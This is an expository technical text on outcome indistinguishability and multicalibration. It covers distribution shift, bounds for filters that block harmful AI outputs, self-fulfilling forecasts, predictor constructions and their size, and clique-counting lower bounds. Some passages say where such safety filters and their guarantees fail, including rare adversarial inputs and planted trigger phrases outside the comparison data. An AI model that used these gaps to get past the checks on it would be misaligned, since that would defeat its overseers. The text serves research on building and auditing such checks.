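A predictor that matches its reference in one population can fail in another. The survival program in the earlier example correctly predicted 60% survival on average, but it was too optimistic about the 40% of patients with diabetes and too pessimistic about the rest. Suppose the program is used at a second hospital where 80% of patients have diabetes, and each group has the same ages and survival rates as before. The program still predicts 60% survival on average, but only 47% survive.

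A richer class of distinguishers can protect against this. Let w(x) be how many times as common an input x is in deployment as in the comparison, which statisticians call the density ratio, and let W be the largest value of w(x). In the second hospital, w(x) is 2 for patients with diabetes and 1/3 for the others. Suppose the class contains a distinguisher that accepts a harmful output with probability w(x)/W and rejects everything else. Its advantage in the original comparison is at most ε, and multiplying by W shows that the predictor's excess harm rate in deployment is at most Wε. This bound is 2ε in the second hospital, where the share of patients with diabetes is double that in the comparison.

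*Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) proves that multicalibrated predictors keep their guarantees on a new input distribution, even one that nobody knew about in advance, if some function in the class approximates the density ratio well. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) had made the stronger assumption that multiplying a function in the class by any of the relevant density ratios gives another function in the class. If the class also satisfies a condition on learning, a single predictor comes close to the best possible accuracy on all of the new distributions.

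This reply works only for changes in how common the inputs are. If a new treatment changes the survival rate of patients with the same files, the density ratio doesn't capture it. The reply is also weak against people who search for inputs on which the system fails. If an attacker keeps sending a request that made up one in a million of the original inputs, W is a million, and the bound is useless unless ε is far below one in a million. The reply gives no bound for requests that never occurred in the comparison, such as a planted trigger phrase.

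### How small epsilon has to be

The tolerable rate for a catastrophe may be extremely low. Suppose people will accept at most one catastrophic output in a billion, and the reference never produces any. By a standard statistical rule, a run of n harmless outputs gives 95% confidence that the harm rate is below about 3/n. Confirming a rate below one in a billion would therefore take about three billion harmless outputs, each reliably checked. For ordinary harms such as bad medical advice, where one case in 10,000 might be acceptable, about 30,000 would be enough.

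A predictor with a smaller ε also takes more computation to train. One response is to require indistinguishability only where it affects a decision. A loss function can express the decision-maker's priorities, as in the earlier umbrella example, and the distinguishers then compare only losses. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* divides this requirement into two conditions.

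- Decision OI: someone who acts on the predictions has nearly the same average loss on real outcomes as on simulated ones.
- Hypothesis OI: the same is true of someone who follows any rule in a benchmark class instead.

Together these guarantee good decisions, as Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025) explain in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*. In the simulated world the predictions are correct by construction, so acting on them is at least as good as following any rule. Moving to the real world changes the loss from acting on the predictions by at most ε, and likewise the loss from following a benchmark rule. The real-world loss from acting on the predictions is therefore at most 2ε higher than that of the best rule in the benchmark class.

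The filter is an example of this. Let the loss be 1 for releasing a harmful action, 0 for releasing a harmless one, and t for blocking any action. Releasing an action is then better than blocking it when its probability of harm is below t, which is the rule the filter already uses. Blocked actions have the same loss in both worlds, so Decision OI for this loss requires only that the rate of actions that are both released and harmful differ by at most ε between them. The filter bound used this same condition, so it needs only one distinguisher. With Hypothesis OI as well, no rule in the benchmark class could have run the filter with a total loss more than 2ε lower.

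A predictor may have to serve many people with different thresholds. Okoroafor and colleagues show that Decision OI for all bounded losses is equivalent to a threshold condition: for any given value, the average prediction must match the average outcome among all inputs whose predictions fall below that value. This condition is easier to satisfy than ordinary calibration, because mistakes in opposite directions at neighbouring values can cancel out, whereas ordinary calibration error adds up the mistakes at every value.

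*Panprediction* (Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2025) extends this to many groups at once. In its example, a doctor in intensive care, a discharge planner and an actuary all use the same predictions of medical emergencies, but they care about different errors and different patients. A panpredictor lets each of them do nearly as well as with a model built for their own purpose. The number of samples needed to learn one grows as 1/ε³, or as 1/ε² if the predictor may randomise. According to Okoroafor and colleagues, the method in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, which handles only a single population, needed 1/ε¹⁰. At an ε of 0.01, ignoring factors that depend on the groups and rules, 1/ε³ is a million samples and 1/ε¹⁰ is 10²⁰.

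The permitted error is larger for small groups, but it grows only with the square root of their rarity. Suppose a type of action makes up 1% of all actions, 90% of the actions of that type are released, the threshold is 0.001 and ε is 0.0001. The guarantee in *Panprediction* limits the harm rate among the released actions of this type to 0.0021. An ordinary distinguisher for the type, with the same ε, would limit it only to 0.012.

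This efficiency comes from checking only some losses and groups, which someone has to list before training. A harm that affects none of the listed losses can go unnoticed. The results also cover only yes-or-no outcomes. Balakrishnan and colleagues leave open whether panprediction is as efficient for outcomes with more than two possibilities, such as a language model's answers.

### Predictions that change the outcome

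Schools in the United States use early warning systems to identify students who may not graduate. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, point out that if a school gives a student extra help because the system predicted a low chance of graduating, and the help works, the prediction can look like a mistake. Economists once doubted that accurate public forecasts were possible, since people may react to a forecast in ways that make it wrong.

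Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that indistinguishability is still achievable no matter how the predictions influence outcomes. An efficient method finds a predictor, possibly randomised, whose predictions match the outcomes they bring about, but that predictor may be very bad.

In Perdomo's example, publishing a forecast p makes an event happen with probability p + 0.01 if p is at most 1/2, and p − 0.01 if p is higher. Every fixed forecast is wrong by 0.01. But a forecaster who picks at random between 1/2 and a number just above it is right on average, and can pass every test that varies continuously with the forecast. This forecaster's mean squared error is about 1/4, close to the worst possible here. Always forecasting 0 would make the event happen only 1% of the time and give a mean squared error of 0.01, but it would fail the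 tests whenever ε is below 0.01.

Self-fulfilling predictions raise a more direct safety concern. Suppose a forecast that a bank has a 90% chance of failing scares its customers so much that it fails nine times in ten, while after a forecast of 5% it would fail one time in twenty. Each forecast is indistinguishable from the outcomes that follow it, and one can't tell from the outcomes alone that the first forecast causes the failures. Bengio and colleagues would train their predictor without feedback from the effects of its answers, so that it isn't rewarded for choosing one such forecast over the other.

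The filter bound can still hold despite this problem if the comparison uses outcomes from after the filter went into use, because those outcomes already include people's reactions to it. It may fail with older records. The argument from a safe reference fails more easily, since an acting system's outputs also affect its later inputs. An imitator that takes one unusual action may then face a situation that no human in its data faced, and its next action may be even more unusual. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) gives the first formal results for an imitator in an environment that never resets, including finite bounds on its errors.

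Kim and Perdomo address this by predicting the outcome of each possible decision separately. For each student, the predictor gives one probability of graduating with extra help and another without it. Nature is then fixed again, because the true probability depends only on the student and the decision. They prove that a predictor of moderate size can support nearly optimal decisions for many goals at once, including conflicting ones, and that an algorithm can learn such a predictor from data in which the decisions were random.

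The method assumes that decisions affect only outcomes, not which students enrol. It also requires trying decisions at random, which is reasonable for tutoring but not for actions that might be catastrophic.

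## Building an indistinguishable predictor, and how large it becomes

Every bound in the previous section assumed a predictor that passes. Dwork and colleagues prove that such a predictor exists for any class of distinguishers and any ε, and their proof gives a procedure for constructing it. The procedure searches for a distinguisher that can tell the current predictor from nature, uses it to correct the predictor, and repeats until it finds none.

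### Auditing and updating

Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Supersimulators*, correct the predictor by the same amount each time, which keeps the analysis short. Their version works like this:

1. Begin with the predictor that assigns 1/2 to every input.
2. Search the class for a distinguisher A with an advantage above ε. If there is none, stop.
3. If A accepts real outcomes more often than simulated ones, raise p(x) by ε wherever A would accept x only with outcome 1, and lower it by ε wherever A would accept x only with outcome 0. If A accepts real outcomes less often, do the opposite. Leave all other predictions alone.
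4. Replace any value above 1 with 1 and any value below 0 with 0, then return to step 2.

The new predictor in step 3 is a program that receives x, runs the old predictor, runs A once with each outcome, and adds the correction, so nobody has to go through all the inputs.

To see why the procedure stops, let p*(x) be nature's true probability, and let d(x) be 1 where A accepts only outcome 1, −1 where it accepts only outcome 0, and 0 elsewhere. On input x, the real outcome is 1 with probability p*(x) and the simulated one with probability p(x), so A's acceptance rates differ by d(x)(p*(x) − p(x)). Averaging over inputs gives

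advantage of A = E[d(x)(p*(x) − p(x))],

taking the case where A accepts real outcomes more often. Now let D be the mean squared distance E[(p*(x) − p(x))²]. The update replaces p with p + εd, so

new D = D − 2ε · E[d(x)(p*(x) − p(x))] + ε² · E[d(x)²].

The first expectation is the advantage, which is greater than ε, and the second is at most 1, so D falls by at least 2ε² − ε² = ε². Clipping values to the range 0 to 1 can only bring them closer to the true probabilities.

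Every true probability is within 1/2 of 1/2, so D starts at 1/4 or less. D can't go below 0, so there can be at most 1/(4ε²) updates, which is 25 when ε is 0.1 and 2,500 when ε is 0.01. A real circuit also has to round its numbers, and Dwork and Tankala's bound with rounding is 1/(3ε²).

Dwork and colleagues shift the predictions by half of A's measured advantage instead of by ε, so that larger errors lead to larger corrections. If ε is 0.1 and A has an advantage of 0.4, their update lowers D by at least 0.12, compared with at least 0.07 for a shift of ε.

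The true probabilities appear only in the analysis. The procedure itself needs samples of real outcomes and a way to search the class, and the search can take a great deal of computation. D may also stay far from 0. On the hidden halves, the starting predictor already passes, so the procedure stops before its first update and D stays at 1/4.

### Repairing the survival program

The procedure can also start from an existing predictor, such as the survival program from the original table, which gives patients over 65 a 40% chance of survival and everyone else an 80% chance. In this example, ε is 0.05 and the class contains three distinguishers. The first accepts survivors over 65, the second accepts survivors with diabetes, and the third accepts all survivors.

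Only A_diabetic has an advantage above ε, at 0.08. It accepts real outcomes less often than simulated ones, so the first update lowers the prediction for every patient with diabetes by 0.05. The advantage falls to 0.06, which is still above ε. After a second update, the predictions are 0.3 for older diabetic patients and 0.7 for younger ones. A_diabetic now has an advantage of 0.04, and the other two distinguishers are also below 0.05, so the procedure stops.

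The repaired program is still wrong about older diabetic patients, since only 20% of them survive. The repair also made the overall total wrong, because the program previously predicted the correct number of survivors, 600, and now predicts 560. With a smaller ε, this new error would have triggered another update.

Fixing one error can create another, but the argument about D shows that the repairs eventually end. An update may undo part of an earlier one, but it always brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities on average, so the procedure can't return to an earlier set of predictions. For example, if each patient's true probability is the survival rate in their row of the table, D falls from about 0.027 to 0.020 and then to 0.015.

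### Why size depends on access

The limit on the number of updates is the same at all four levels of access. A distinguisher that queries the predictor or reads its code uses the current version. Once that version is fixed, the distinguisher's output depends only on the input and the outcome, so the derivation above still applies. The size of the finished predictor differs between levels, because its circuit has to contain everything the distinguishers used.

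Suppose every distinguisher has size at most s. At the two lower levels, each update adds at most 3s to the predictor's size: two copies of the distinguisher A, one for each outcome, plus a few arithmetic operations. A distinguisher with sample access also needs the current prediction, but the circuit has already computed it. After 25 updates the predictor has size about 75s, and in general its size is of order s/ε².

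A stricter requirement can take more distinguishers even at these levels. Dwork and Tankala compare multiaccuracy with a strong form of multicalibration, which limits the error in every group at once for almost every prediction. Multiaccuracy takes on the order of 1/ε² distinguishers, and the multicalibration construction takes on the order of 1/ε⁴. At an ε of 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 distinguishers for multiaccuracy and 100 million for multicalibration. Calibrated multiaccuracy is popular partly because it stays at order 1/ε², with some extra arithmetic.

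With oracle access, a distinguisher can run the predictor on up to q inputs of its choice. The finished predictor has to answer those queries itself, so its circuit needs a copy of the previous version for each one. Two runs of A require 2q copies, and one more copy supplies the prediction to be corrected. So

new size ≤ 3s + (2q + 1) × old size.

If q is 10, each update multiplies the size by about 21, and after 25 updates the bound is roughly 10³³ times s. Even if s is only 1,000, a machine doing 10¹⁸ operations a second would need about 30 billion years to make one prediction with a predictor of that size. In general, the bound is s times a power of q, with an exponent of O(1/ε²), meaning at most a constant times 1/ε². Halving ε therefore multiplies the exponent by four.

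This is a worst case, and many classes of distinguishers should allow much smaller predictors. Take the identical twins from the earlier example, and suppose each distinguisher makes a single query, always about the patient's twin. The general formula gives a size of about a trillion times s after 25 updates. But the queries only alternate between the same two files, so a circuit that keeps track of both twins' predictions can reuse them at each update and needs only about 150s.

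With code access, the size depends on how much work the distinguishers do on the code. Dwork and colleagues consider three cases:

- If the work grows only with the square root of the code's length, the predictor's size is at most of order s/ε⁴. Such a distinguisher can't even read the whole program once the program is long.
- If the distinguishers mainly run the program on inputs of their choice, the size is similar to the size for oracle access, with some overhead for decoding the program.
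- If the work can grow as a fixed power of the length, such as its square, the bound is doubly exponential in 1/ε².

In the last case, each update can square the size of the predictor or increase it even more. If the size starts at 1,000 and is squared 25 times, the result is a number with about 100 million digits.

| Access | Bound on the predictor's size | Size after 25 updates, if s is 1,000 |
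|---|---|---|
| None, or the prediction | order s/ε² | about 75,000 |
| 10 queries | s times 10 to the power O(1/ε²) | about 10³⁶ |
| Code, with work growing as the square of its length | s to the power 2^O(1/ε²) | a number with about 100 million digits |

These bounds don't depend on how complex nature is. Most functions of 100 bits need circuits with around 10²⁸ operations, but for any of these functions, a predictor with 75,000 operations can pass every distinguisher of size 1,000. Nature affects which distinguishers succeed and in what order, but in every case D starts at 1/4 or less and each update lowers it by at least the same fixed amount.

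This independence is less useful at the upper levels. A table of nature's true probabilities, if they were known, would be a predictor that passes at every level. For inputs of 100 bits, the table has about 10³⁰ entries, far fewer than the 10³⁶ operations in the middle row. The bound for 10 queries is smaller than the table only for inputs longer than about 120 bits. Patients' files are much longer than that, but a predictor of size 10³⁶ is too large for a hospital to use. Part of this growth is unavoidable under standard hardness assumptions.

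### Supersimulators

A distinguisher that reads a whole program has to be larger than the program, so a predictor that passes at the code-access level passes against distinguishers larger than itself. Dwork and Tankala point out that this was already implicit in the 2020 construction, and that it is surprising even when the distinguishers can't see the code. They call such a predictor a supersimulator.

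The theorem covers any yes-or-no function of n bits, any power k and any ε. For some size s, there is a predictor of size at most s that passes every distinguisher of size up to sᵏ. The size s depends on the function but stays below a limit that depends only on n, k and ε.

The proof uses the same audits and updates, but the class of distinguishers grows with the predictor. With k = 2 and a starting size of 1,000, the first audit covers all distinguishers of size up to a million. If the predictor passes, it has passed against distinguishers much larger than itself, and the construction stops. If it fails, the update makes it about as large as the distinguisher it failed against, at most around a million, and the next audit covers sizes up to 10¹². At an ε of 0.1, the predictor can fail at most 33 times, so it must eventually pass.

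Earlier results seemed to rule this out. In 2009, Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan proved the standard theorem, which gives a predictor somewhat larger than the distinguishers it passes, and they argued that this couldn't be improved much. For any size m, there is a function that a circuit of size about nm can compute, but that no predictor of size m gets right much more than half the time. A distinguisher of size about nm can compute this function and accept only the outcomes that match it, so it accepts every real outcome but little more than half of the simulated ones.

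Dwork and Tankala's new theorem avoids this problem by fixing the function first and letting the predictor's size depend on it. The counterexample fixes the size first, then picks a function that is slightly too hard for a predictor of that size. Given the hard function for size m, the procedure in the new theorem keeps enlarging the predictor until it can compute the function or pass the distinguishers' tests for some other reason. Chen, Chung and Liao gave another argument against small predictors in 2018, but it applied only to predictors that use the distinguishers as black boxes.

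A predictor that passes sufficiently large distinguishers needs almost nothing more to pass at the middle levels of access. A distinguisher somewhat larger than the predictor can contain a copy of it and compute the prediction itself. Dwork and Tankala note that such a predictor, once its outputs are rounded, must be approximately calibrated, and even multicalibrated for the simpler distinguishers it started from. If the distinguishers are large enough to contain q copies, the predictor also passes at the oracle-access level with q queries.

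A supersimulator seems to address the worry that someone with more computing power than the predictor could tell it from nature, but the guaranteed range of sizes is enormous. In Dwork and Tankala's example, with k = 100 and ε = 0.1, the range for s runs up to n^(10³⁰⁰). Because this bound is polynomial, the theorem is useful in proofs. In their 2026 paper, for instance, Dwork and Tankala replace an efficient testing procedure with a simpler stand-in that must withstand distinguishers slightly larger than itself. But someone who wants to build a predictor learns only that a suitable size exists somewhere in that range.

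### Data that arrive one at a time

The audits so far compare the predictor with samples from a fixed source. Farina and Perdomo's online method doesn't need a fixed source, and it succeeds even against an adversary who knows how it works, as long as the adversary can't predict the method's random choices in each round.

The outcomes need not have true probabilities, so the guarantee is about totals. Over T rounds, the sum of a test's values on the actual outcomes is within a constant times √T of the sum expected on simulated outcomes. Perfect forecasts would not do noticeably better, because even if the outcomes were random draws from the forecasts, chance alone would produce a difference of about √T.

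The method is easiest to follow for a yes-or-no outcome. Before each forecast, it gives every candidate value p a score based on its past errors, with more weight on rounds where the input and the forecast were similar to the present input and p. A positive score means that in those rounds the outcome occurred more often than forecast. The method then chooses as follows:

- If the score is positive even at p = 1, it forecasts 1.
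- If the score is negative even at p = 0, it forecasts 0.
- Otherwise the score changes from positive to negative somewhere in between, and the method forecasts the value where it crosses zero. If the score jumps over zero, the method picks at random between two values on either side of the jump.

Whatever the outcome, the new error can't reinforce the old ones on average. The square of the accumulated error therefore grows by at most a fixed amount per round, so after T rounds the accumulated error is at most of order √T. Audit-and-update instead relies on a quantity that must fall with every correction.

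When there are many possible outcomes, the forecast is a list of d numbers and there is no single crossing point to look for. Finding one suitable forecast can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a two-player game, a problem with no known efficient method. Farina and Perdomo instead look for a random mixture of forecasts, which recent algorithms can find quickly.

For tests built from a moderate number of features, the computation in round t is polynomial in d and grows as log t. Reaching an average gap of ε takes total time of about 1/ε², ignoring logarithms and the factors that depend on d. If there are too many features to list, the method has to use all its past forecasts in each round, and the total rises to at most 1/ε⁴. An older technique for finding the mixture would take up to 1/ε¹². For ε = 0.01, these three figures are 10⁴, 10⁸ and 10²⁴.

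Earlier methods for outcomes with more than two possibilities had to go through the tests one by one, so the class of tests could not be very large. Farina and Perdomo's method can handle infinite classes. In their language example, a fixed neural network turns the text so far into a vector of features, and the class contains every linear function of those features. If the feature vector and the test's weight vector each have length at most 1, the average gap after T tokens is at most 4/√T, whatever the size of the vocabulary. 160,000 tokens therefore guarantee a gap of at most 0.01. In another example, the method predicts students' exam scores and gets both the average and the spread right in every group that a small decision tree can define.

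The method avoids the exponential growth at the upper levels because its tests have only sample access. They receive statistics of the current forecast but cannot query what the method would have forecast for another input.

The method must also receive each outcome before the next round. This is practical for rainfall and text, but a predictor of five-year survival would make many thousands of forecasts before its first correction. The guarantee covers only the average over the whole sequence. After a million rounds, the bound in the language example is 0.004. For a test with values between 0 and 1, the gap could be 1, the largest possible, for 1,000 rounds in a row and add only 0.001 to the average.

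## Lower bounds on the cost of passing simple distinguishers

The sizes in the previous section come from one construction, and a better construction might give much smaller predictors. Dwork and colleagues prove that such improvements are limited for distinguishers with oracle access, if a well-studied counting problem is as hard as it seems. They describe a set of outcomes and some fast distinguishers for which every predictor that passes must be slow.

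At the two lower levels of access, a predictor needs only moderately more computation than the distinguishers. Oracle access lets a fast distinguisher detect errors that would otherwise take it too long to find, because the predictor's answers to its queries can supply most of the computation.

### Counting cliques

A k-clique is a set of k vertices in a graph with an edge between every two of them. Checking every set of k vertices in a graph with n vertices takes about nᵏ steps. Faster ways to count k-cliques are known, but in all of them the exponent still grows in proportion to k.

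Counts of small cliques make it easy to count larger ones. Every i-clique that contains a vertex v consists of v and an (i−1)-clique among v's neighbours. Adding up over all the vertices counts each i-clique i times, so

i × (number of i-cliques) = Σ (number of (i−1)-cliques among the neighbours of v),

with the sum running over all vertices v. For example, take five people who all know each other. Each person has four acquaintances, who form four triangles, so the sum is 20. Dividing by 4 gives five 4-cliques, which is correct.

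This is a downward self-reduction, which answers one question about i-cliques by answering n questions about (i−1)-cliques. Repeating it down to the smallest cliques is slow, because n questions become n², then n³, and so on. But someone who could get the (i−1)-clique counts without computing them would need only about n³ steps, mostly to write out the n neighbour graphs.

### A ladder of harder questions

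Dwork and colleagues build their outcomes from this reduction. Each input is a graph and a number i from 1 to k, called its rung here, and the outcome depends on the number of i-cliques in the graph. Each rung has an equal share of the inputs. Rungs 1 and 2 only require counting vertices and edges, while rung k is the full k-clique problem.

An outcome has to be 0 or 1, but a clique count can be a large number. As in the hidden halves, the input therefore also includes a random selection of binary digit positions, and the outcome is 1 if the count has an odd number of 1s in those positions. Someone who can get outcomes for any selection can recover the whole count one digit at a time, because the outcomes for two selections that differ only in one position differ exactly when the count has a 1 in that position.

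There is one distinguisher for each rung. The distinguisher for rung i, Aᵢ, works as follows:

1. If the input is on another rung, reject it.
2. For each vertex, form the graph of its neighbours and query the predictor to find how many (i−1)-cliques that graph contains.
3. Add up the counts, divide by i, work out the correct outcome, and accept if the given outcome matches it.

A₁ does the calculation itself, without queries. Each of the others checks the answer to a hard question using the predictor's answers to easier ones, much as the medical board used a prediction about one twin to check a prediction about the other.

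Suppose a predictor is correct on every rung below i but gives 1/2 for every input on rung i. Then Aᵢ accepts all real pairs from rung i and half of the simulated ones. Since rung i has 1/k of the inputs, the advantage is 1/(2k). Dwork and colleagues set ε to 1/(100k), so the advantage is fifty times the permitted amount.

Errors on rung i−1 could hide errors on rung i, because Aᵢ would then use wrong counts. But if rung i−2 is correct, the distinguisher for rung i−1 detects those errors. The same argument continues down to A₁, which doesn't depend on the predictor's answers. So the lowest rung with too many errors always gives some distinguisher an advantage above ε.

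### Why the errors don't build up

A predictor can pass with a few errors on every rung, but the argument so far treats each rung as either correct or badly wrong. On rung 1, an ε of 1/(100k) allows simulated outcomes to be wrong for at most 1% of the inputs. Wherever the prediction is on the wrong side of 1/2, the simulated outcome is wrong at least half the time, so the rounded predictions can be wrong for at most 2% of the inputs. On higher rungs the proof allows 6%, because the distinguishers are randomized and occasionally err.

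Even a 6% error rate would make the next check unreliable if nothing corrected the errors. With 100 queries and an independent 6% chance of error in each, all the answers would be right only 0.2% of the time. The errors might also fall mostly on the neighbour graphs that the distinguisher needs.

Goldreich and Rothblum's 2018 worst-case to average-case reduction solves both problems. To count the cliques in a particular graph, it queries the clique counts of a small number of random graphs and combines the answers. The result is correct with probability at least 2/3, even if the answers are wrong for just under a quarter of all random graphs. The distinguisher repeats this process enough times that taking the majority answer reduces the chance of any error in all its counts to at most 1%.

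The 6% limit is just low enough for this reduction. The method for recovering digits works for a graph as long as the predictor is wrong for fewer than a quarter of the selections. If the predictor is wrong for 6% of all inputs, it can be wrong for a quarter or more of the selections on at most 24% of the graphs, which is below the 25% that the reduction by Goldreich and Rothblum can tolerate. Aᵢ therefore gets reliable counts from rung i−1, and passing Aᵢ keeps the errors on rung i at 6% or less, so the same argument applies to the next rung.

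At the highest level, applying the same repair once more turns the predictor into a randomised program that counts k-cliques correctly in any graph. This program takes only slightly longer to run than the predictor, so the predictor can't be much faster than the fastest method of counting k-cliques.

### The clique-counting theorem

Suppose that for some α > 0, no randomised algorithm counts the k-cliques in n-vertex graphs in time o(n^(αk)). Then for graphs with d vertices, there are outcomes of the kind just described and k distinguishers, each taking about d³ steps and making about d queries, such that any predictor that passes them all with ε = 1/(100k) has running time at least d^(αk), up to a factor of a power of log d. If counting k-cliques also requires circuits of size n^(αk), a similar bound holds for the predictor's circuit size.

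The same α has to work for every k. If α could depend on k, α = 2/k would always work, since just reading the graph takes about n² steps. The theorem would then require only d² steps from the predictor, fewer than the distinguishers use.

The distinguishers are fast only because the theorem counts each query as one step. In a real audit, each query requires running the predictor, so auditing a slow predictor is also slow. At the code-access level, the distinguishers run the program themselves, and the same reasoning applies only if they have enough time to do so.

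The theorem rules out a general construction whose predictors have a size polynomial in both the distinguishers' size and 1/ε, however the outcomes are generated. It doesn't show that predicting survival takes a lot of computation, because Dwork and colleagues designed these outcomes for the proof. Since k is 1/(100ε), the lower bound is d to a power of order 1/ε, while the construction in the previous section has an exponent of order 1/ε². Clique counting can't close this gap, because a program that counts cliques exactly is itself a predictor that passes, so passing on these outcomes never takes more computation than counting.

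### A theorem from a weaker assumption

Dwork and colleagues prove a similar theorem from the assumption that the classes BPP and PSPACE are different. BPP contains the yes-or-no problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. PSPACE contains those that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. This assumption is weaker than the one about cliques, because if the two classes were equal, a single polynomial-time algorithm would count k-cliques for every k, and its exponent wouldn't grow with k.

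In this theorem, the ladder comes from a PSPACE-complete problem that Trevisan and Vadhan constructed in 2007, which has both reductions the proof needs. The distinguishers run in polynomial time, and no polynomial-time predictor passes them all. This gap is larger than in the clique theorem, where the predictor's running time is still polynomial for any fixed k.

In other respects the result is weaker. The number of rungs grows with the length of the input, so ε has to shrink. If inputs of length n needed n² rungs, ε would have to be at most one in a million for inputs of 1,000 bits. In the clique theorem, by contrast, ε stays at 1/(100k) however large the graphs are.

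This theorem also requires a far more powerful Nature, because computing the outcomes can take exponential time. The inputs are easy to generate, but no efficient process is known that produces inputs and outcomes together. The theorem therefore doesn't apply if efficient physical processes determine the outcomes that people want to predict. The clique theorem can still apply, since its outcomes take only polynomial time to compute for a fixed k.

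### What the refutation of ETH changes

When Dwork and colleagues published their theorem in 2020, one of the main reasons to believe that clique counting is hard was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999. ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula made of three-part conditions on N yes-or-no variables has a solution. It states that, for some c > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(cN) steps.

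OpenAI announced an algorithm that refutes ETH on 26 October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later, with a proof that a computer has checked. One of the company's internal models had found its core on 16 October without human input. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, the running time is

2^O(N log log N / √log N).

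The exponent grows more slowly than N, but only slightly. Ignoring constants and using logarithms to base 2, log log N / √log N is 1 at 65,536 variables and still 3/4 at 2⁶⁴ variables. Both algorithms count solutions, so they also refute the counting version of ETH.

Graph colouring shows how ETH supports the hardness of finding cliques. Suppose we want to colour the N vertices of a graph with three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. We divide the vertices into k groups and list the valid colourings of each group, of which there are at most 3^(N/k). These colourings become the vertices of a new graph, in which we join two colourings if they belong to different groups and don't conflict. A k-clique in the new graph then gives a valid colouring of the original graph. If an algorithm could find k-cliques in n-vertex graphs in n^o(k) steps, with an exponent growing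 more slowly than k, it would solve the colouring problem in about 3^o(N) steps, which ETH implies is impossible.

The argument shows that a fast clique algorithm would give a fast colouring algorithm, but not the reverse. A fast algorithm for colouring or 3-SAT that works in some other way leaves open whether there is a fast algorithm for cliques. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow makes this point in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, where he writes that the consequences of ETH may still be true although ETH is false.

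Rewriting a clique problem as a formula doesn't give a fast clique algorithm either, as Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, explains. Suppose we want to find a 12-clique in a graph with 1,024 vertices. Naming a vertex takes 10 bits, so naming all twelve takes 120 variables. Each condition that two of the twelve aren't a particular unconnected pair involves 20 variables. This number grows with the graph, but the new algorithms require conditions of a fixed length. We can split each condition into three-variable ones, but this adds new variables every time. If half of all pairs are unconnected, there are about 35 million conditions to split, so the final formula has hundreds of millions of variables. Running the new algorithms on it would be much slower than trying every setting of the original 120 variables.

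### Faster ways to count cliques

Refuting ETH therefore removes a reason to believe the clique assumption but does not refute the assumption itself. A direct refutation would need a clique-counting algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than k.

The standard fast method, which Nešetřil and Poljak published in 1985, uses matrix multiplication. To count 12-cliques, it builds a new graph whose vertices are the 4-cliques of the original, of which there are at most n⁴. It joins two of these vertices if together they form an 8-clique. Each triangle in the new graph is a 12-clique divided into three groups of four. There are 5,775 ways to divide a 12-clique like this, so the number of 12-cliques is the number of triangles divided by 5,775.

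Triangles can be counted quickly by cubing the graph's adjacency matrix and adding up the diagonal of the result. *Finding Hypercliques Faster Than Brute Force* (2026) notes that this sum is exactly six times the number of triangles. Multiplying two N-by-N matrices takes about N^ω steps, where ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication. With N = n⁴, counting 12-cliques takes about n^(4ω) steps. In general, counting k-cliques takes about n^(ωk/3) steps when k is divisible by 3.

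Until this year, the best known upper bound on ω was about 2.372, which gave a running time of n^9.49 for detecting 12-cliques. OpenAI has since lowered the bound to 9/4, and *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) uses this result for clique detection. The running time falls to n^9 for 12-cliques and to n^(0.75k) for k-cliques.

For 12-cliques in graphs with 100 vertices, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, ε is 1/1,200 and each distinguisher takes about a million steps, or a millisecond on a machine doing a billion steps a second. If n⁹ steps is the best possible, the theorem implies that a predictor that passes needs about 10¹⁸ steps, or 32 years, for each prediction. If the distinguishers were equally large but couldn't make queries, the general construction would give a predictor that takes about 24 minutes.

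For every sufficiently large fixed k, Vassilevska Williams and Zamir can now count k-cliques faster than n^(0.75k), in time n^((ω/3 − c)k), where c is a positive constant that doesn't depend on k. *Counting 6-Cliques in O(n^5.97) time and O(log n) space* (Jabal Ameli, Mohrin and Nederlof, 2026) describes this result and adds an algorithm that uses less memory but more time. For 6-cliques, it takes n^5.97 steps, compared with n^4.5 for matrix multiplication.

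Vassilevska Williams and Zamir refuted the k-Clique Conjecture, which held that no algorithm could lower the factor ω/3 in the exponent. *Finding Small Satisfying Assignments Faster Than Brute Force* (2020) states the conjecture in full. Dwork and colleagues had used a version of it to put a specific number on their lower bound, and that number is now too high for large k. Their theorem still holds with a smaller α, because the new exponent, (ω/3 − c)k, is proportional to k.

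If α is smaller, the same gap appears only at a larger k, and therefore at a smaller ε. The table shows the conditions under which a predictor must take about d⁹ steps to pass distinguishers that take d³.

| α | k needed | ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 12 | 1/1,200 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 1/1,800 |
| 0.25 | 36 | 1/3,600 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 1/9,000 |

Even if the best possible exponent for counting k-cliques grew only like √k, a weaker version of the theorem would still hold, and it would require d⁹ steps at k = 81. The gap would disappear only if the exponent stayed at 3 or below for every k. The proof also shows that, whatever the exponent is, any predictor that passes can be used to count k-cliques with little extra work, and any program that counts cliques on every rung can serve as a predictor that passes. A faster algorithm for either task would therefore speed up the other.

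### Weighted cliques, 3SUM and shortest paths

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026), also from October 2026, presents algorithms based on a discovery by Anthropic's model Claude. They solve 3SUM, which asks whether three of n given numbers add up to 0, in n^1.9992 steps. They also find the shortest paths between all pairs of n points in a network (APSP) in n^2.9995 steps. Theorists had conjectured that the exponents 2 and 3 were the best possible. For a million numbers, n^1.9992 is only about 1% less than n², so the savings are tiny in practice. These algorithms do not refute the clique assumption, which concerns a different problem.

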